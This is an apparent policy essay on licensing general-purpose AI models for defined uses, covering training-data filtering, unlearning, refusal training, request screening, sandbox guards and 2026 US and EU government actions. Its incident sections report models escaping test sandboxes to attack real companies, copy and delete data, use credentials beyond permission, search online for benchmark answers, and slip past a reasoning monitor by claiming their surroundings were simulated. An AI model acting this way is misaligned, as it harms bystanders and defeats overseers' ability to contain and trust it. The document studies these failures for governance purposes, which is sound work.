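Regulators can use more than one test. Anderljung and Korinek point to aviation, where the authorities approve a new aircraft before it flies and separate rules cover who may fly it, how crews maintain it and where it may land. Aguirre's tiers and the EU's AI Act also combine different kinds of test. Deciding what should follow from each result is harder.

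Computing power is best used to decide which developers must report their plans and submit models for testing. Developers can estimate it before training, when no other measure is available. If the threshold catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork and a few weeks of tests, whereas under an outright ban they would lose the whole product. Because a computing threshold misses small, specialised models, the regulator would also need other grounds for requiring tests, such as training on biological data or derivation from a more capable model.

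Legislators would still have to decide how the threshold for that trigger changes over time. If it starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and falls threefold a year to keep up with better algorithms, it will be near 10²⁴ after four years and will cover far more developers. If it rises with the largest training runs, it will continue to cover only a handful of companies, but more models below it will have abilities that once alarmed legislators. A falling threshold makes more sense where the concern is help with pathogens, since newer models don't make people more resistant to a virus. A rising threshold is easier to justify in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the newest models to find and repair flaws before attackers with older models exploit them.

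Test results could then determine which protections a model needs and who may buy it. A pass should be provisional, because someone may later find a way to get more capability out of the same model. Anderljung and Korinek want companies to repeat their assessments when that happens. Declared use would come last and set the terms of each sale.

Under such a scheme, the chemistry tutor from earlier might run on a small model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ordinarily too little to prompt a review. But if the model had learned from a frontier model, its developer would have to disclose that, and testers would use the best methods they knew to try to get instructions for a dangerous synthesis from it. If they succeeded, the regulator could refuse the licence or approve the tutor only with protections that stop pupils, and anyone posing as a pupil, from using that ability.

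## Can a general-purpose model be held to its licensed use?

A licence for a defined use assumes that the product will stay within that use. The model behind the chemistry tutor can do much more than teach chemistry. The developer can try to change the model so that it lacks the other abilities or does not use them. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and control what pupils send, what the model returns, what the software can access and who may buy the product.

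| Method | When it applies | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving material out of training | Before or during training | Whatever the model can work out from general skill or look up |
| Removing knowledge ("unlearning") | After training | Often the knowledge itself, which a little more training brings back |
| Training refusals | After training | The ability, behind a habit of declining |
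| Screening requests and answers | In use | The ability, for anyone who gets past the screen |
| Restricting tools and permissions | In use | The ability, and any harm the remaining access allows |
| Vetting customers | At the point of sale | The ability, in the hands of approved users |

### Leaving material out of training

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which an automatic filter had removed documents about dangerous biology. The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats but matched the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, as someone who had downloaded the weights might do. The filtered models resisted this training for up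 to 10,000 steps, whereas protections added after training had usually failed within a few dozen. But the filtered models could use the missing facts when given them in a prompt, so access to a search engine could restore some of the lost capability.

Filtering did much less to reduce hacking ability. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving an existing model, Kimi K3, far more post-training, the stage in which a model that can already predict text practises useful tasks. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes practice across "hundreds of downstream domains". Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to attack software rose steadily as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security material scattered through the general training data and to security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both before publishing the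 weights, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

The company measured the effect with an in-house test that gave the model up to three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw in real software into a working attack. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model on 81 percent. K3 had succeeded on 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

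The extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. That doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but an attacker could make up much of the difference by trying again. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.81, and *p* is about 0.43. The chance of at least one success is then 89 percent with four attempts and 94 percent with five. Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are beyond the model however often it tries. Still, one or two extra attempts may be enough to offset the cuts.

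Much of attacking software is programming. The attacker has to read unfamiliar code, work out where it breaks, write an exploit and fix it when it fails. Moonshot kept the data that teach these skills because its customers want a model that has them. Facts about a particular pathogen appear in relatively few documents, so a filter can find most of those documents, but debugging appears throughout the data used to train a coding model.

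Moonshot filtered material only from the later stages of training, so the model kept everything K3 had already learned, and the result does not show how well filtering from the start would work. Moonshot also aimed only to avoid advancing the frontier of hacking ability with freely available weights, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A regulator could reasonably accept filtering as a protection against narrow, specialised knowledge, but should be much more sceptical of a company that says it has filtered hacking out of a model it sells for programming.

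### Removing knowledge afterwards

Retraining a large model on filtered text costs as much as training it the first time, so researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge from a finished model. It is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped showing it. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by retraining "unlearned" models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then asking about others that nobody could guess from the first set. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

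Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that even an ideal version of unlearning can be undone. They trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. The imitating model behaved correctly, but a little further training restored the lost ability. Training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs worked much better, because the fresh model picked up the behaviour without the hidden ability. In experiments on language and arithmetic, a variant of this method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, but still needed 60 to 80 percent as much computation.

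A school that rents an AI tutor through an API cannot retrain the model unless the developer offers that service, so unlearning that takes little compute may be good enough there. If a tutoring company has downloaded the weights, only unlearning that takes a lot of compute offers much protection.

### Training a model to refuse

Most developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and a company that builds a product can add its own written rules, such as an instruction to discuss only chemistry. Neither measure removes any of the model's abilities. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition to make agents break such rules. Participants sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 agents in 44 realistic settings, and more than 60,000 succeeded, about one in 30. Nearly all the agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100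 attempts, and more capable models were not much harder to defeat.

Refusal training is still useful because most pupils will not make even ten attempts. But a licence for a sensitive use also needs controls outside the model.

### Screening a billion requests

Developers often add a screen, a separate program that checks both requests and answers and blocks any that look forbidden. Suppose a service receives a billion requests, of which 10,000 are forbidden, and its screen catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

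Forbidden requests missed: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

Lawful requests flagged: 999,990,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one in 102 blocked requests is actually forbidden, even though both error rates are low, because lawful requests outnumber forbidden ones by 100,000 to one. For even half of the blocked requests to be forbidden at the same catch rate, the screen could wrongly flag only about one lawful request in 100,000.

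The million mistakes would also fall more heavily on specialists such as toxicologists, whose questions often resemble a request for a nerve agent, than on people asking for cake recipes. If 90 percent of the mistakes fell on 10 million lawful requests from chemists, biologists and security engineers, the screen would block 9 percent of those requests.

A second, more careful check can reduce the number of lawful requests blocked. Suppose it is applied only to the requests the first screen flagged, and that it again catches 99 percent of the forbidden ones and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the lawful ones. Lawful requests blocked fall from a million to about 10,000, while forbidden requests missed rise from 100 to 199. The rise will be smaller if the two checks tend to miss the same requests. In 2026, Anthropic used a two-stage search of its own records to look for cases where models had reached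 the internet during tests. A first scan reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude, the company's model, then reviewed.

The developer could also close an account after, for example, three flags. Someone who sends only forbidden requests would then have about a 3 percent chance of getting one through before losing the account. But a lawful customer who sends 1,000 requests, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, would have an 8 percent chance of losing their account too. An attacker could also open another account unless the developer checks identities.

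Real screens have improved quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested screens on one of Anthropic's models with 10,000 computer-written attacks. The attacks worked 86 percent of the time without the screens and 4.4 percent with them. The screens also refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic, which would be 3.8 million requests in the example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cut the refusal rate on ordinary traffic to 0.05 percent with a two-stage design. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests than the previous version. The company says its protections are as strong as before.

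A screen's blocks are more likely to be correct when the product is narrow. Suppose the chemistry tutor receives a million requests and 5 percent of them are off the subject, mostly history homework. A screen with the original error rates would catch 49,500 of these and wrongly block 950 chemistry questions, so 98 percent of the blocked requests would be outside the licence. A wrongly blocked pupil can easily rephrase the question, so the developer can also use a stricter screen. The screen still has trouble with dangerous questions about chemistry, which are as rare among the pupils as anywhere else and look much like the lawful ones.

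### One model, two products

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that both are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

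This arrangement is already close to a licence for defined users, and it removes the hardest cases from screening. If the company approved the chemists, biologists and engineers in the example and turned the screen off for them, it would avoid 900,000 of the million false alarms. But it would have to trust the applicants' staff and computer security, because anyone who broke into an approved laboratory's account would get the unscreened model.

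Vetting customers also does not prevent harm that a model may cause on its own while working for an honest customer. In several tests in 2026, the customers were professional safety testers, and the model caused the harm.

### Simple guards around an untrusted model

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in safety-critical computing, treat the AI as an unreliable component and put simpler systems around it to check what it does, rather than rely on its good behaviour. Assurance in engineering means a justified belief that a harmful failure will be very rare, for example no more than once in a million demands. Testing alone cannot establish this for the most critical systems, so engineers also need to understand how a system works inside, which Bloomfield and Rushby judge currently infeasible for machine learning.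 If engineers can assure the outermost checking system by conventional methods, they can make a strong claim about the whole system while assuming little about the AI. Engineers have long handled bought-in software of uncertain origin in a similar way.

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its invoices. A guard of a few dozen lines of code could allow only payments of up to 500 dollars each to 40 approved suppliers, with a total limit of 5,000 dollars a day, and hold any other payment for a person to review. An engineer can read all of the code. The agent might still pay the wrong supplier, but it cannot lose more than 5,000 dollars a day, even if someone has tricked it.

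The guard limits the damage but does not change how often mistakes happen. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes damage and frequency as the two components of risk and reports that training and protections have steadily reduced the frequency. The damage an agent could do has grown because companies keep giving agents more access. By May 2026, it was routine for Claude to have enough access to take down one of Anthropic's internal services, which the company would have rejected a year earlier. By contrast, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. TechInformed reports that the centre also wants organisations to decide, before connecting an agent to real data, who owns it, who approves its access and who can stop it.

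Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards cannot be simple. A guard that keeps a driverless car away from other vehicles has to detect them, which takes machine learning. Similarly, no short program can tell whether a paragraph about chemistry would help someone make a weapon. For such cases, they propose layering simpler or different guards around a guard that uses AI, and they suggest dividing an operational design domain into much smaller ones.

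### Does harmless work make a system narrow?

On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* addresses a different proposal, that companies should keep building more capable AI but use it only for actions that seem safe. It reports that senior people in the field once suggested using a very persuasive AI to talk politicians into banning dangerous AI development. Such a system would only talk and would not need robots or a laboratory.

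The reply is that the work would require dangerous abilities even if each action looked harmless. To persuade almost anyone of almost anything, an AI would have to predict how people react and steer them towards an unlikely result. Abilities that general would also work outside the approved task, just as an AI trained to drive red cars very well could be expected to drive blue ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue on their site that supporters of such plans assume the AI has a narrow range of actions when they discuss its dangers, but assume it can do almost anything when they discuss its benefits. An AI that only writes mathematical proofs might be fairly safe, but nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop someone else from building a dangerous AI.

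The argument is right about the underlying system. A tutoring licence does not remove a general model's other abilities, and anyone who steals the model gets all of them. But the argument is aimed at plans to save the world with AI, while a commercially licensed product only has to be worth buying and fail in ways that people can contain. Proof-writing meets both conditions. Anthropic reports that its new model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. A proof checker is about as close as computing comes to Bloomfield and Rushby's ideal guard, because it is a small program that rejects any invalid step, no matter what produced it.

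The site also suggests that a system clever enough to do such work would be clever enough to notice that it could pursue its goals better outside its operators' control. The operators' safeguards would then have to withstand a system that was trying to get past them.

### The escapes of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents in which its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had their usual safety training but ran without the screens and monitoring that protect Anthropic's products. The company later found a fourth incident, from January.

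*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

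Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as it then usually did in hacking tests, and switched the screens off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The same month, K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also drew scrutiny for getting out of a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

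These cases support Bloomfield and Rushby in one respect. Anthropic believes that a simple barrier, cutting the environments off from the internet as intended, would have prevented its four incidents. But the testers had relied on that barrier without checking it. A safety case should rely on a guard only after someone has tested it, and the test should be repeated whenever the setup changes.

The OpenAI case is harder for their approach. Engineers who assure a guard usually have accidents in mind, such as a worn part or a programming mistake. A hacking model can search the guard for a flaw and may be better at finding one than the people who built the guard. This is a strong reason to keep guards small and run them on machines the model cannot reach.

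Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it examined in depth. The cyber screens on Fable 5 would have blocked all of them. The check that examines each action before it runs, which Anthropic builds into products such as its coding agent, would have blocked two. New monitors that look for recklessness in a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. A monitor that only checks for outside connections cannot be misled this way, because it does not rely on the model's explanations.

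The evidence on whether a general-purpose model can be held to its licensed use is mixed. The models had permission to attack only pretend targets, but they attacked real companies with the same skills that the exercise called for, so the restriction had not narrowed what they could do. However, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, that agents coordinated with each other, or that they tried to hide what they did. The models acted recklessly and tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. When researchers reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 carried on even when researchers made the simulation less believable, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

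### The weakened sandbox

Companies usually run agents in a sandbox, which cuts them off from most of the surrounding computer system and the internet. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of what Anthropic's models do when the sandbox has a hole. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the test uses 26 deliberately defective sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Each scenario sets a routine maintenance task and places something useful outside the sandbox, such as a file, a password or an imitation internet service. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell or allow the model to leave the sandbox. The whole test runs inside a sound outer sandbox, which keeps it away from real systems.

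Pogorelec reports that in tests of this kind, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. The rates depend on what testers count. The newest models reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios, but they used something from outside without reasonably believing they were allowed to in only 0.6 to 1.6 percent, compared with 25.8 percent for Mythos 5.

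Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software, so the fall in misuse was not due to a loss of skill. Developers can evidently make a general model much less likely to misuse an ability without removing the ability. The argument about red and blue cars leaves this out. Anthropic is not sure what caused the improvement but suspects that training on respecting boundaries helped.

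Testing itself may also explain some of the fall. Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested, and in the experiment described earlier, Fable 5.2 cheated less when its instructions mentioned a benchmark. The 3.1 percent figure is therefore better evidence of progress since Mythos 5 than of how the model will behave in actual use.

Of the easy remedies Anthropic tried, a paragraph of instructions worked best. It described the sandbox and its limits and told the models to stop and report if they lacked permission. With these instructions, the models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96 percent less often. Anthropic also tried giving the models a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox, and checking each action before it ran. With all three measures, five of the six models never misused anything outside the sandbox, and Mythos 5 did so in 0.1 percent of cases.

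That is impressive, but far from once in a million. Even if Anthropic ran 1,700 independent scenarios without a failure, the calculation used earlier for reactors would only support a failure rate below about one in 570. The instructions also work only if the model follows them, so they are not a guard in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense.

Engineers can reduce escapes from a sandbox by repairing it, without changing the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sandbox in 100 has a usable hole and that a model uses the hole 3.1 percent of the time. A service that runs a million tasks a day would then have about 310 escapes a day. If engineers found and closed nine out of ten holes, that number would fall to 31. An inspector could check the repairs by testing the sandboxes, but nobody yet has an equally direct way to check a model's inclinations.

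## What limits have governments placed on AI releases so far?

In 2026 the US government twice restricted access to frontier models, both times because of their skill at attacking software, although it had no statute for the purpose. The European Union has such a statute, but it doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model.

### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order concerns the defence of government computers, but Section 3 covers new models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how strong a model's cyber abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. It may also give the government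 access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

All of this is formally voluntary. The section states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. A threshold based on cyber abilities would also miss a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

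### Fable and Mythos withdrawn

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. Three days later it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone.

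The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's protections, prompting the model to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did very little to keep these capabilities from attackers.

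Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government has defended its decision without publishing the evidence. S&P Global quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, as saying the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers from the centre later tested Fable's old and new protections and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

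On 26 June the department relaxed the controls to let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, which Anthropic described as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became publicly available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new screen that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. DW reports that the commerce secretary, in a letter, linked the decision to promises from Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to major new models, quicker reports of serious bypasses and computing power for joint research.

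The episode showed that there was no agreed scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun to draft one. It would score how much more a bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. A regulator could use such a scale to decide when a flaw justifies a recall and when a repair is enough, but would need someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

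### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The other restriction was a request from two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science and technology, which asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 without issuing a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released the model on 26 June to around 20 companies. The government had approved each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need government approval for each customer.

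OpenAI complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release a few weeks later. But it objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including network defenders.

For a short time, then, both companies were allowed to supply a frontier model only to named users. The government had chosen those users partly for the work they do, which is fairly close to a licence for defined users. But it published no terms for how they could use the models.

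### Is access to a model an export?

The letter to Anthropic relied on two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for transactions that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Kessler said such a letter needs no formal sign-off from the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce can therefore act quickly, but with less oversight.

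Mayer Brown says this use of the law is new in several ways. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet, without receiving the code, is not an export. A bill now in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think it has none. The rule also concerns military intelligence in particular countries, which makes it a strange basis for restricting every foreign person.

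The government's most promising answer is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If a foreign laboratory can do this, access to a model might in effect transfer the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies by comparing models to ordinary software. When a company in the United States gives a foreigner a program in the form that a computer runs, the rules don't treat this as an export to the foreigner's country, even though a skilled engineer could slowly reconstruct the source code. The article argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access an export either. This is a good reply but may not be decisive, because distillation has become a routine way to build models and a court might think it a more realistic route to the technology than reverse engineering.

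Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later. If the case ends because the controls were lifted, the next company to receive such a directive will face the same uncertainty.

### Licensing in practice

Conner (2026) calls the American arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise describes the framework as voluntary in name only. Ball argued in Hyperdimensional on 26 June that the order actually made approval before release mandatory, citing Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

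Whether the label fits depends on what a company can expect if it refuses. No law requires a developer to show the government a new model. But in June one developer lost its two best products overnight and got them back after promising, among other things, more access for government testers. OpenAI received its request from the White House less than two weeks after that letter, and a company in its position would naturally treat such a request as a condition for selling its model.

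This is an unusual kind of licensing. Reactor applicants and Waymo had published rules to meet and a way to get a hearing, whereas Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday that gave no details of the security concern. The company has said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

### What is still secret

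The order gave officials until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework, and the White House announced that it was finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News later reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether a participating company may still share its models with foreign governments.

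Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the records, and the government handed over 132 pages in September. The AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement with the group.

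The NSA has a decent reason to keep its tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass them, or to fail them on purpose, and attackers would learn what the agency considers most dangerous. Those risks don't apply to the review procedure. The government could publish who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal without revealing any test questions.

### Three kinds of rule in the EU

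The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans certain practices and sets requirements for systems with certain purposes and for general-purpose models.

The bans have applied since February 2025. They prohibit, for example, using AI to infer employees' or pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The bans depend on how a system is used, regardless of its capability, so they cover a crude program that reads emotions in a classroom but not a far more capable one that writes software.

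The second set of rules depends on a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system is high-risk if it is intended for certain purposes, such as choosing between job applicants, assessing people's credit or marking pupils' work. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, write instructions and design the product so that a person can oversee it. In most of these fields the provider assesses its own compliance, so no regulator has to approve the product first. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and education.

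The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and apply whatever the model is for. A developer must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

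### When a general model gets a high-risk job

The chemistry tutor shows how the sets of rules apply together. The list of high-risk purposes does not cover explaining reactions to pupils, but it does cover evaluating what they have learned, even if the result only changes what the software teaches them next. If the tutoring company added a feature that marked answers and used the marks to choose the next lesson, its product would probably become high-risk, even though the underlying model had not changed. The company would take on the provider's duties. The model's developer would keep its own duties for general-purpose models and would have to tell the company what the model can and cannot do.

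Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. A school that used a general chatbot to mark an entrance exam would therefore need the same risk management and documentation as a software company. The chatbot's maker would have to give the school information and technical access, unless it had clearly stated that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

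This is stricter than American medical-device law, which mainly binds the seller. On paper, it closes the gap left by a vague declared purpose. But the Act assigns responsibility for a change of purpose much better than it detects one. A head teacher who pastes exam scripts into a chatbot is unlikely to know that the school has just become the provider of a high-risk system, and no inspector will see it happen. The developer can also avoid the duty to help by including one sentence in its terms of use.

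### The Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

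These powers would have allowed an action like the one against Fable in June, but under published rules and with possible fines for failing to comply with requests for information. They still apply mainly after release. A developer that has completed its tests and notified the Commission can sell a model without waiting for an answer.

The Act may soon face its first large test. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed the escapes described earlier. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. It also reported that some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such testing.

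The lawyers are relying on an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but a test that reached the real world by accident may not count as one. It should protect a developer better if the escaped model was an unreleased prototype than if customers could already buy it. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could do little about harm a model caused to bystanders during testing, even though it could recall a model that might harm customers.

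### Proposals before Congress

American legislators have several possible replacements for the June arrangement. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that did not take part, or withheld information the department asked for, could not release its model and would face a fine of at least a million dollars a day. The bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, so a developer whose model did badly in all of them could still sell it unless Congress later acted on the department's findings.

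In October 2026, Politico published a confidential version of Anthropic's draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the outside evaluators who test models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic admitted that the wording of this part was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than legislation already before Congress.

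The requirement that a risk be "imminent" is hard to meet. California's vehicle regulator faces a similar test, but it can act first and hold the hearing later. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to win in court before it could stop anything. Capability tests show what a model could help someone do, but they seldom show that anyone is about to do it. A judge might well find that a model able to design a pathogen posed a grave risk but not an imminent one. If the developer then published the weights, a later ruling would come too late to prevent their release.

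In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published by OpenAI, the company's head of global affairs asks Congress for mandatory rules based on capability (Lehane, 2026). The rules would require common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents, but only of the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems. Lehane also wants shared standards for when development should slow down or stop, but does not name a body that could enforce a stop. For now, OpenAI promises to stop development on its own when it cannot make a system safe enough.

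| Proposal | Who could stop a release | On what evidence | Approval for certain uses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Federal government, if the developer stays out of the testing programme | Refusal to take part or to supply information | No |
| Anthropic's draft, as reported | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | No licence to which a limit could attach |
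| OpenAI's appeal | No public body named | Capability tests and independent assessment | Not proposed; duties grow with capability and risk |

None of these would license a frontier model for some uses and not others. Some bills do distinguish between uses, by covering only particular kinds of decision. One is the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which covers algorithms that affect matters such as jobs, housing and credit. The Congressional Research Service cites it as an example of mandatory evaluation before deployment. ControlAI's application licence would go much further than anything in the table. The companies propose rules based on how dangerous the model itself is, which is reasonable for hacking and pathogens, and would leave the uses of a released model mostly to other laws.

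States have kept legislating in the meantime. In September 2026 Lehane endorsed four bills that California's legislature had passed. One would require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, to screen for dangerous orders. Jeremy Howard prefers this approach to limits on models, and it can be applied without judging what any model can do.

### Does the Constitution allow a licence?

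An American licensing law would also have to survive in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the likely challenges and concludes that Congress could require approval before release if it drafted the law carefully. Scher also helped write MIRI's proposed international agreement, so he wants such laws to succeed.

Congress would have to act first, because under the major questions doctrine the Supreme Court expects an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance. Just Security made the same point about the June order, arguing that the president could not have created a permit system without a statute. Even with a statute, an agency may take years to write a rule, and by then developers will have replaced the models that prompted it several times.

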